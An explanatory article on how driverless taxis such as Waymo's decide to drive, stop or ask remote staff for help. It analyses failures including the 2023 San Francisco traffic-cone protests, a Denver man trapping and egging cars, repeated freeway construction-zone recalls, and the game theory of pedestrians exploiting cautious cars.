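# Simple tricks and repeating loops that defeat driverless cars

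## How a driverless taxi decides to drive, stop or ask for help

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with no human driver inside, within a mapped service area. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the industry in the United States; Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and others run or test smaller fleets. Some robotaxis have failed in situations that any human driver could have handled by removing an object or finding an exit. People in San Francisco stopped the cars by setting a traffic cone on the hood, and in Scottsdale, Arizona, a Waymo car repeatedly circled a car park with a passenger inside. Such failures could mean that the cars' software represents the world too shallowly, or just that the designers had not provided for these situations. The explanation depends on which of the system's several parts failed.

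### From the sensors to the planner

In an ordinary case, a robotaxi is carrying a passenger down a street with one lane in each direction, and a delivery van is stopped ahead in the same lane with its hazard lights flashing.

The car detects the van with three kinds of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures precise shapes and distances by timing reflected laser light, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a detailed map. Waymo treats this map as a "prior", an expectation that helps most where visibility is poor and leaves the onboard computer free to work on whatever is new. The map shows the lane but not the van, so the car has to get all its information about the van from the sensors.

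A neural network then turns the sensor readings into objects. The one described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) merges the three streams over time and outputs objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that carry detail no label captures. The van becomes, roughly, a stationary vehicle of a certain size at a certain distance. Waymo also uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text that can describe a scene and read the words in it. Waymo trained this model with Google's Gemini and uses it for rare scenes in which the geometry alone would be misleading. In the company's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire but there is enough clear road to drive past, and the model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. The model runs too slowly to control a car in real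 time, so it supplies hints while the faster network handles the moment-to-moment driving.

Next the system predicts how everyone else will move. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes a Waymo method, borrowed from language models, that treats a short movement as a word, a path as a sentence, and traffic as a conversation in which each participant's next move depends on the others'. For the van, the system mainly needs to predict whether it will stay put. The robotaxi should wait a few seconds if the van is about to pull away, but the wait could be ten minutes if the driver is upstairs with a parcel. The van's size and position are not enough to tell which is true.

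The planner is the software that uses these predictions to choose the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. It might hold the car behind the van, or let an oncoming car pass and then edge out across the centre line. In Waymo's design, a learned model proposes paths and a separate onboard validation layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

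### The router and dispatch

If the van fills the whole street, no path the car could take over the next few seconds will get it past. The router, the software that chooses which streets to take to a destination, must find another way round. Waymo tells riders that its cars may change route to avoid a busy intersection or because traffic kept them out of a turn lane, and that the best route for its cars may differ from a human driver's. Waymo has also said that construction zones and the boundaries of its service area affect routes.

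Those boundaries are part of the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and conditions that engineers designed the driving system for. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has to approve the domain, and Waymo has filed a statement and map of the one approved on 21 November 2025 with the state's utilities regulator. The domain can shrink as well as grow. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways because of trouble with construction zones, and began to bring them back in Phoenix on 29 July 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). California regulators later banned them from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide, as Hogan recounts in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A car barred from freeways will sometimes take routes that puzzle its passenger, even when its sensors and planner are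 working properly.

Dispatch is the fleet-level system that decides where each car, occupied or empty, should go next. Companies publish little about it, and outsiders see its effects mostly in emergencies. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Dispatch also sent the robotaxi to our street. The planner's task does not include the purpose of the trip, so a car can drive well throughout a pointless journey.

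### When no path is rated safe

In a harder case, the van leaves too little room to pass, cars keep coming the other way, and a truck has pulled up close behind. The system finds no action that it rates as safe, so the car makes a fallback stop. It stops, or stays stopped, where it is or at the nearest place it can reach.

Such a stop should bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Whether stopping in a traffic lane counts is disputed. The usual reference is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE that sorts driving automation into levels. At level 4 the system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, whereas at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard to set minimum requirements for this condition. In his view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably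 belongs at level 3, regardless of the level its maker claims.

Many stops end without help. Waymo tells riders that the car sometimes needs a moment to work out how to proceed. In 2023 it also introduced recorded messages that a stopped car plays to people around it, for instance when someone stands so close that it cannot move (Waymo, 2023).

If the stop drags on, or sooner if the scene is ambiguous, the car contacts remote assistance, the staff who answer its questions or suggest a path, usually without steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes an exchange of questions and answers in which the staff member sees live video from the outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. In our example, the car might ask whether the van is parked. The staff member could mark the lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane,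 or draw a suggested path. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a truck needs to get through a narrow, blocked street, and the staff member's guidance lets the car make room by using a private driveway, which its software normally avoids.

The driving system checks the operator's answer before acting on it. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, gives the example of a construction site where some cones are out of line and others have fallen over. The operator reports that the right lane is closed and the left one is open. The system then checks its own sensor data to see whether it detects the left lane clearly and whether anything is in it. Depending on the result, it accepts the guidance, asks for clarification, or rejects the guidance and keeps the car where it is.

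When all of this fails, Waymo sends a member of its Roadside Assistance team, who parks nearby, gets into the driver's seat and drives the passenger to the destination. Waymo promises riders that the team will arrive within a few minutes.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a United States senator, asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, ruled out any remote driving of Aurora's driverless trucks. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave a similar answer. Waymo's agents give advice only when a car requests it, and they do not watch cars continuously or steer them. They do tasks such as checking whether a cabin is clean or suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents take seconds to answer on average, and in the vast majority of requests the car resolves the question before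 they reply. The car also does not have to follow the advice. McNamara cited a video in which a Waymo car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. He named one exception to the rule against moving cars remotely. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Nobody had used this tool outside training.

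Tesla gives its remote operators more control. Karen Steakley, its director of public policy, told Markey in Tesla's reply that they may drive the car directly as a last resort, taking over at no more than 2 miles per hour and going no faster than 10. This is meant to let them move a badly placed car without waiting for a person to reach it.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, disputes the distinction between advising and driving. He argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators, who work the controls from a distance. Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop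 sign out after a remote agent gave it wrong information. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests a limit to the car's ability to check advice. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists, but if it asked for help because it couldn't interpret the scene reliably, it may have little to check the answer against.

The number of staff also limits how quickly cars can get help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. This is enough when cars need help at different times, but during the San Francisco power cut many needed it at once, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Smith suspects a wider weakness in how the industry sorts and assigns such requests, which could make delays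 worse than the staff shortage alone would.

Cars seem to need less help with vans than they once did. Samuel Wempe of Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote in his company's reply that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. He credited better lane changes and avoidance. Motional does not disclose the total number of interactions, so these percentages do not show the number of requests per mile.

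### Which parts are learned, and how much companies disclose

Waymo began in 2009 with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes its gradual move to fewer, larger models. The Waymo system of 2025 and 2026 uses learned models to detect objects, predict movements and propose paths. The largest models would not fit in a car, so engineers train much smaller networks to reproduce their output and run those on board.

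Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favour "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said his team gave up its explicit, modular code because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's engineers say they tried pure end-to-end systems, but that these did not meet their safety requirements. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo because of its head start.

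It is less clear how much the cars still rely on written rules. The limits and traffic laws in Waymo's validation layer are fixed constraints, but Waymo calls the layer itself "AI-based". Other behaviour looks rule-based, such as treating a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and keeping off private driveways. Waymo's public descriptions don't specify whether programmers wrote these behaviours as instructions or the cars learned them in training.

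The companies keep most of the details private. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo revealed somewhat more of its architecture in December 2025, when its cars were under scrutiny for killing pets. But all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in. McNamara also withheld incident logs, operating manuals and the exact boundaries of the system as confidential business information. An outsider who wants to know why a particular car stopped will rarely see the record of the planner's choices.

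### Three readings of a failure

Outsiders can often observe how a car behaves when the situation changes a little. Three interpretations of a failure lead to different expectations about that behavior.

Shallow understanding means responding to surface cues without a model of what things are, what they are for and what people intend. Suppose the robotaxi goes round stopped vans only because their hazard lights are flashing. It would then wait indefinitely behind a van with broken lights, even if the back doors were open and a man was carrying parcels to a house. It would also try to overtake a van that was rolling towards a parking space with its lights flashing. Its behaviour would change when the scene looked different but meant the same thing, and fixing one version of the problem would tend to leave the next unsolved.

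An unhandled input is a situation for which the system has no suitable response, though engineers could add one without changing how the system works. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes these as situations the cars "have no script to handle". For example, the robotaxi may cope with vans on two-way streets but have no response to one that blocks the only exit of a car park. If so, the failure should have clear limits. It should occur whatever the van's colour and whether or not its lights are on, but not when a second exit is open. Once engineers add a map correction, a rule or new training examples, the car should handle that case and similar ones from then on. If they had to repeat the fix for every new kind of van, that would be evidence against this explanation.

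Designed caution is stopping or yielding because the designers chose that response to doubt. *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, gave this explanation when its cars stalled in San Francisco. Cruise said it had built the cars to pause when they were unsure of the safest path. A stop of this kind should depend on the amount of doubt rather than the identity of the object, so a van, a fallen branch and a sheet of plastic should all produce the same stop if they leave the system equally unsure. The stop should end when information arrives. Designers can make such stops rarer by requiring less certainty, but this increases the risk. Waymo gives a similar explanation for how its cars behaved during the power cut. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes requested confirmation first,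 under a protocol that Waymo says it set up "out of an abundance of caution". Waymo responded by sending the cars information about outages so that they would cross more decisively.

The same event can be interpreted in more than one way. A car may stop because it has met something it has no response for, and its designers preferred stopping to guessing. A critic can still reply that a system that understood what a delivery van was doing there would not have needed to stop.

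## Traffic cones in San Francisco and Denver

In July 2023 activists in San Francisco showed that they could stop a robotaxi by setting a traffic cone on its hood. The car halted, flashed its lights and stayed where it was until someone intervened. Neither company involved has explained why this works, so it is unclear how much the trick reveals about what the cars understand. Part of the problem is that the car can't remove the cone, as a human driver would. Judging the cars' understanding became harder in 2026, when Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

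### The Week of Cone

The activists belonged to Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against the dominance of cars and for cycling, walking and public transport. The group had staged street pranks before. In 2022, according to Mission Local (2023), members blocked in cars parked in the Valencia Street bike lanes, using signs that imitated the apologetic notes some drivers leave on their windscreens. They also made about two dozen signs for often overlooked bus stops, but the city's transit agency took many of the signs down. Many members worked in technology, and they likened the coning to hacking in its original sense.

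The group's complaints about robotaxis were mostly practical. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, quotes posts in which it accused the cars of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, adding to traffic and being a "surveillance nightmare". City departments shared some of these complaints. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, said her department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, in which cars had run over hoses, blocked fire engines or driven into the scene of a fire. The transit system had 12 reported incidents between September 2022 and March 2023, including one in which a robotaxi stopped just in front of a light-rail train's path.

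The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services in the state, was due to decide on 13 July whether Waymo and Cruise could carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours. Safe Street Rebel named the run-up to the vote the "Week of Cone" and told its followers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty, and place the cone gently on the hood. The commission voted in August instead and approved the expansion by 3 to 1, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). Soon afterwards the Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet, but that was because one of its cars had collided with a fire engine. The cones brought the group much attention, including some 4.6 million views for a single post, but are not known to have changed any votes.

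Mission Local's reporter went out with four members on the evening of 8 July. They rode bicycles, with cones in the front baskets, along streets where they knew the cars were common. Within about 45 minutes they had stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street, and at 10:40 p.m. they stopped a second Cruise at Fell and Baker. On their best night that week they stopped about ten, although they sometimes recognized a Cruise car by its name as one they had already stopped. They avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of an intersection. They also tried to leave occupied cars alone, but the dark windows made this difficult. After a woman inside a Waymo swore at them, they agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

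According to the KQED piece, which NPR produced, a car with a cone on it sat still and its side lights began to flash orange. In the activists' experience, company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that the cars were stuck until a technician came to reset them.

Cruise told Taylor that the pranks had little impact on its fleet, which is believable. Cruise had about 300 cars out at night before the August cut, and Waymo had about 100 out at any one time, so ten stopped cars came to roughly one in forty of the two companies' cars. Cruise did warn that the cones could cause congestion. Waymo called the coning vandalism and said it would report unwanted interference to the police. The city's transit agency, a regular critic of the cars, would not endorse the protest either, because a disabled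 robotaxi can hold up buses and emergency crews no matter who disabled it. The protest therefore risked adding to the group's main complaint, that robotaxis block the street.

### Why a cone on the hood stops a car

Press accounts disagree about why the cones stop the cars. Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as sure signs of an emergency, so they stop when they detect one on the hood. KSL TV reported that the cone triggers the car's "safety system", a vague term. In *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, Tangermann (2026) gives two explanations, that the companies have programmed the cars to treat cones as no-go zones and that the protesters paralyse the cars by blocking their cameras.

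A simpler possibility is that the car may detect a solid object directly in front of it that never goes away. This explanation doesn't require blocked cameras or software that treats cones specially. The planner can steer around a cone standing in the road, but a cone on the hood moves with the car, so every path forward starts with an object already touching the car. A system that rejects any path with a risk of collision could then run out of paths and make a fallback stop.

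NPR asked both companies why a cone could disable their cars, and neither responded. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that "this understanding of how AVs [autonomous vehicles] operate" was incorrect. The spokesperson was presumably referring to the idea that a cone signals an emergency, but did not give a correct explanation.

NPR spoke to Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Irvine, who had studied how ordinary objects by the road can disrupt driving software. He thought part of the reason was that companies make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, a car will sometimes fail to drive normally when it would be safe to do so. This explanation is plausible, but Wan had worked with open-source material, and his findings were not based on Cruise's or Waymo's cars in particular.

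An experiment could distinguish between these explanations without access to the companies' software. If the cone works by blocking the car's view, a cardboard box of the same size should also stop the car, and a flat orange mat should not. If the car reacts to the cone as a warning sign, the box should not stop it, but a small toy cone might. If the car stops because an obstacle stays ahead of it, any large enough object should work, whatever its colour or shape. The activists report using only cones, so their reports don't show which explanation is right.

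NPR reported that the car stays frozen until someone removes the cone, whereas KSL TV reported that a technician has to reset the car. If removing the cone was enough, the software was still running normally and had stopped only because of the obstacle. A reset would mean that the car had entered a state it could not leave by itself, perhaps because its designers wanted a person to inspect any car that somebody had tampered with. Neither outlet ties its account to a particular company, and both could be right, since Waymo and Cruise ran different software.

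Blocked cameras look like the weakest of the proposed causes. Both companies mounted their main sensors on the roof, so a cone on the hood could hide only part of the view ahead, and Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar. Partial blockage may still have added to the system's uncertainty. The persistent-obstacle explanation fits both what observers saw and how Waymo describes its planner, but that description dates from 2025, two years after the Week of Cone, so the explanation remains a reasonable conjecture.

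### What a driver who understood the scene would do

Suppose a taxi driver has stopped on Steiner Street and a masked cyclist puts a cone on the hood. The driver knows at once that it is a prank and that the cone has nothing to do with the road ahead. She also knows that the cone is light and that the cyclist will soon be gone. She gets out, puts the cone on the pavement and drives off, all in perhaps half a minute.

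The driver in this comparison has two advantages over the car, since she understands the scene and can reach the cone. To judge the understanding alone, imagine that her door is jammed. She still knows exactly what has happened, but her options are poor. She could set off slowly and hope the cone slides off, or brake sharply to throw it clear, but either way it might roll under a passing cyclist. She could ask a passer-by to lift it off. Or she could turn on her hazard lights and call for help, which is nearly what the robotaxi did.

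When a car stopped by a cone waits for a person, that is weak evidence of shallow understanding, because even a system that fully understood the prank would need someone to remove the cone. A remote agent with a camera view could immediately recognize the cone but couldn't lift it, and at Waymo the driving system may reject the agent's advice if its own sensors still detect something in the way.

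The designers also had to consider that the object on the hood could be a child who has climbed up or a pedestrian the car has just hit, and driving off could kill them. Waiting ten minutes because of a cone does much less harm. If the software cannot tell a cone from a person with very high confidence at such close range, stopping for anything large on the hood is a sensible rule.

That defence is only partly convincing, because these cars identify cones on the road every day. If the system labelled the object as a cone and stopped anyway, it lacked a suitable response, which would make the hood cone an unhandled input. If it registered only an unknown mass, its recognition had failed as well. The car's log, or the question it sent to remote staff, would show which happened, but outsiders have seen neither.

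A driver with a jammed door might still do some things better than the car. She would probably creep to the kerb before calling for help, rather than leave her taxi in the middle of Steiner Street. She would recognise the group when it came back the next night, and she might ask a passenger to get out and move the cone. Each of these steps depends on knowing that the cone is a harmless joke, and the reports describe no coned car doing anything similar. Engineers could perhaps program a car to move to the kerb without making it able to recognise a prank. The companies might also prefer not to send passengers out into traffic.

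Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry at the University of Washington, told NPR that the protest showed how things in the real world can confound even very sophisticated machines. That is a fair description of the result, but it doesn't establish whether the cars misinterpreted the cones or just couldn't do anything about them.

### The egg thrower of Denver

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), it started with "dozens" of cars and a 60-square-mile service area. In the following weeks, a man began trapping the cars and throwing eggs at them. The Denver Post and Denverite reported the story on 24 November, and other outlets soon repeated it.

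The Denver man's method is more forceful than the one in San Francisco. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, he stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, places cones from his trunk around it and throws eggs at it. Occasionally he leaves the robotaxi boxed in. According to the police report, which Tangermann quotes from the Denver Post, in some incidents he threw the eggs without leaving his seat. Witnesses describe a man in his mid-forties with a beard and a ponytail. The Corolla is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor. Several writers have inferred a motive from this, but nobody has confirmed it because the man remains unidentified.

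Some headlines put the number of attacks at more than 30, but the police report gives "approximately 30 recorded incidents". The report's figure is Waymo's own count, which a company investigator gave to Detective Joseph Zahradnik. Waymo sought charges in seven cases. Tangermann reports seven eggings in October alone, which may be the same cases.

At least one attack took place with a rider inside. Jeff Hunley was on his way to the Union Station neighbourhood and filmed the attack on his phone, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which draws on the New York Times. He said he was "more shocked than scared" and had felt safe in the car. He didn't think the attacker had noticed him.

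Waymo said that taking cars out of service for professional cleaning cost it about $2,000, or less than $70 for each of the 30 attacks. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a digest of a Daily Mail story, instead gives about $800 per incident, which would put the total near $24,000. The figures conflict if both cover all 30 attacks, and the $2,000 total appears in more reports.

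The cost matters because prosecutors based their decision on whether there was damage. Philip Reinert, a deputy district attorney, found no criminal charge appropriate and called the dispute a civil matter. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the same office, told the Denver Post that "because there was no damage" it did not believe that a crime had been committed. Jason Dunn, a former United States attorney for Colorado, argues in the Head Topics account that the cleaning bills probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief. After the story spread, Jablow said his office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney on a legal way to stop the behaviour. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the man still faced no charge on 3 December. In explaining their decision publicly, prosecutors discussed the state of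 the car but not the fact that a stranger was holding a taxi in place, sometimes with a customer in it.

The Denver incidents are weak evidence about why cones stop cars. Tangermann groups the man with protesters who obstruct the cameras, but according to the police report, he placed cones in front of the cars and around them, where they would hide very little. The Corolla had also stopped each robotaxi before he put out any cones. A car would ordinarily stay stopped with another vehicle across its path and objects on the road around it, so the incidents do not show whether the 2023 hood trick still works on Waymo's current software.

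The Denver incidents are a cleaner test of understanding than the San Francisco ones, because escaping did not require moving the cones by hand. A human taxi driver in the same spot would have seen the man take the cones out of his own trunk and concluded that they marked no hazard and that he meant her harm. If there was room behind her, she might well have reversed over them to get away. The robotaxis apparently treated the cones as if a road crew had set them out. Recognizing that the cones marked no hazard would have required some understanding of who had placed them and why.

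Letting a car act on that kind of judgement would be risky, though. Road workers also get out of ordinary vehicles and put cones on the street, sometimes in a hurry and with few signs. A car that may drive over cones it classifies as fake will sometimes misclassify real ones with workers behind them, so Waymo may prefer to pay for the cleaning.

### Coned-off freeway lanes

On a freeway, a line of cones means that the lane behind it is closed, even though a car could fit through the gaps between the cones. During 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed this way.

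*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, covers the incidents of April and May. Manufacturers supply the contents of these reports, so the explanation is Waymo's own. In six events in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with construction under way.

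A Waymo did something similar that month while taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée from San Mateo to San Francisco. Slade told CBS San Francisco that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that police chased the car until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40.

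The June recall covered 3,871 cars, all owned by Waymo, which could install the software update itself. The update was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do for a car that had entered a zone. The filing gives 25 June as the start of resumed freeway driving, while Engadget dated the return in Phoenix to 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

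The fix did not solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from the federal notice of a second recall, in November, of more than 4,400 cars. The notice lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, involving both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that a crew had coned off for construction.

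On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective action for those in May. One of the two it cited involved three cars in an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the department dated this incident to 5 November, before the software update, but the three cars in the federal notice entered their closure after the update. There may have been two separate incidents with three cars each, or one of the dates may be wrong. This matters because only an incident after 6 November is evidence against the newest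 update.

Waymo's software cannot be following a simple rule to stop wherever there is a cone, because its cars have stopped for cones placed by pranksters but not for cones placed by road crews. These cases don't establish that the cars generally treat the two differently. If the no-go-zone explanation means that a cone always closes the space around it, the behavior of the seven cars on 18 May contradicts it, at least for freeways in 2026.

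The software may treat a cone mainly as an object it must not hit, which would explain both kinds of case. A cone on the hood or right in front of the bumper would leave the car nowhere to go, while a row of cones with wide gaps would leave plenty of room to drive through. Such a car would have only a shallow understanding of cones, avoiding each one but missing what the row means to drivers.

The recall report allows for a different cause, however. According to NHTSA, the cars in May gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. A failure of recognition fits the hypothesis, but a car with the wrong priorities may have recognised the closure and given it too little weight, for instance because it ranked another danger in its own lane as worse. The remedy addressed both mistakes, but the report does not name the other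 hazards or specify how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

The settings also differ in ways unrelated to cones. A car loses little by stopping at city speed, but a sudden halt in a fast lane can cause a crash, so designers who are equally cautious in both places could build a car that freezes on city streets and keeps moving on freeways. The Week of Cone and the freeway incidents were also three years apart, and many of the cars that Safe Street Rebel stopped belonged to Cruise. Denver is the better comparison because Waymo's cars respected one man's cones there in the same autumn that other Waymo cars drove through closures in California, although a Corolla did much of the blocking in Denver.

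The repetition is better evidence about the freeway failures than the comparison with San Francisco is. Closures defeated the cars in spring and again in autumn, with a recall in between, whereas a problem that engineers can fix once should stay fixed in similar cases. Five of the incidents happened on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars that share the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistake at the same scene, while human drivers mostly misread closures one at a time. The clustering therefore suggests that something about particular closures consistently misled the system.

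The cars' success rate at coned lanes is harder to determine. According to Stumpf, the fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so the eleven incidents in October and November happened over roughly 23 million miles. An unknown share of those miles was on freeways, and the cars must have passed many coned lanes correctly. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

Hogan, writing about the November recalls, thinks the deeper problem is that driving is a social activity. His example is the other incident California cited, in which a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic. Hogan did not recognise this manoeuvre when he first encountered it, but he could tell that the police did not want him to race them, so he stayed behind. Understanding a line of cones takes the same kind of inference, though drivers see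 cones far more often and Waymo has had much longer to prepare for them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy when it announced the second recall on 20 November.

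## Why a cautious car is easy to stop

A pedestrian can stop a robotaxi just by stepping in front of it, without the cones and Corolla that the man in Denver used. Designers want the car to brake for anyone in its path, and people who know this can exploit it. Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked out some of the consequences before driverless taxis were common. His argument applies even to a car that interprets everything around it correctly.

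### Crosswalk chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that meet at a crossing. The pedestrian and the car's passenger would both like to go first, but would much rather wait than collide. The numbers in this table are illustrative and are not Millard-Ball's. Each cell gives the pedestrian's loss first, then the loss to the car's passenger and owner.

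| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Walker waits** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Walker steps out** | 0, 1 | 10,000, 10,000 |

Two of the outcomes are Nash equilibria, which are stable because neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. In one, the walker waits and the car keeps going, and in the other, the walker steps out and the car yields. Which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do, not on the payoffs alone.

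Pedestrians today usually give way to cars, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted (Millard-Ball, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016). Suppose being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting. Stepping out is then worth the risk if the chance that the car fails to yield is below 1 in 10,000. If one driver in 1,000 is looking at a phone and fails to yield, the expected harm from stepping out is 10 times that of waiting, so the pedestrian should wait. If a robotaxi fails to stop only once in a million times, the expected harm is a hundredth that of waiting. A pedestrian in a hurry, for whom waiting is five times as bad, would accept a risk of up to 1 in 2,000.

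Millard-Ball's model produced the same pattern. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian yielded to a conventional car but successfully asserted the right to cross in front of a self-driving one. This works only if the car can see the person soon enough and is going slowly enough to brake. Millard-Ball had not tried it himself, because he always noticed the cars too late.

The calculation applies even to a car that recognises every object, reads every intention correctly and always yields to a person in its path. If a teenager steps off the kerb for fun to make it stop, the car correctly identifies the prank but still has to brake, because the teenager is in the road. Better understanding would help only against a feint. If the teenager leaned forward without meaning to step out, the car could recognise this and keep going.

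To deter people who actually step out, the car would have to pose a credible threat of not stopping. Under the illustrative figures, it would have to hit more than one in 10,000 of them, and no company could program a car to do that. Human drivers pose this threat unintentionally because some of them are careless. Legal liability pushes manufacturers further towards yielding. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, and predicts that such cars will therefore stop or swerve whenever necessary.

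Millard-Ball thought this would put the cars at a serious disadvantage in dense cities. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and other automated cars could cut in, knowing the car behind would brake. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

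Real people may not calculate this way. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* describes an experiment that linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and put 32 pairs of people through the same kind of encounter. Behaviour varied a great deal between pairs and did not match the Nash equilibrium. All the drivers were human, so the experiment doesn't test Millard-Ball's prediction about automated cars, but it suggests that his model is better at showing which behaviour the incentives favour than at predicting how many people will act on them.

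### What people have done to driverless cars

Drivers were taking advantage of cautious cars before Millard-Ball's article appeared in print. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that cars from Google's project, now Waymo, had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers exploited their caution. It also cites a 2016 report that Volvo would leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that other drivers would not try to bully them. Volvo's plan makes sense in Millard-Ball's model, because a pedestrian or driver who can't tell whether a car is automated has to assume that a fallible human may be driving it.

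Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, also complained of bullying. According to Gizmodo Australia, he said pedestrians made mean-spirited remarks and gestures at the test cars, and drivers tailgated them or refused them the right of way at four-way stops. People did this even though the cars were filming them. The same article cites a New York Times report of 20 acts of vandalism against Waymo cars in Arizona between 2017 and the end of 2018, including tyre slashing and an incident in which someone pointed a gun.

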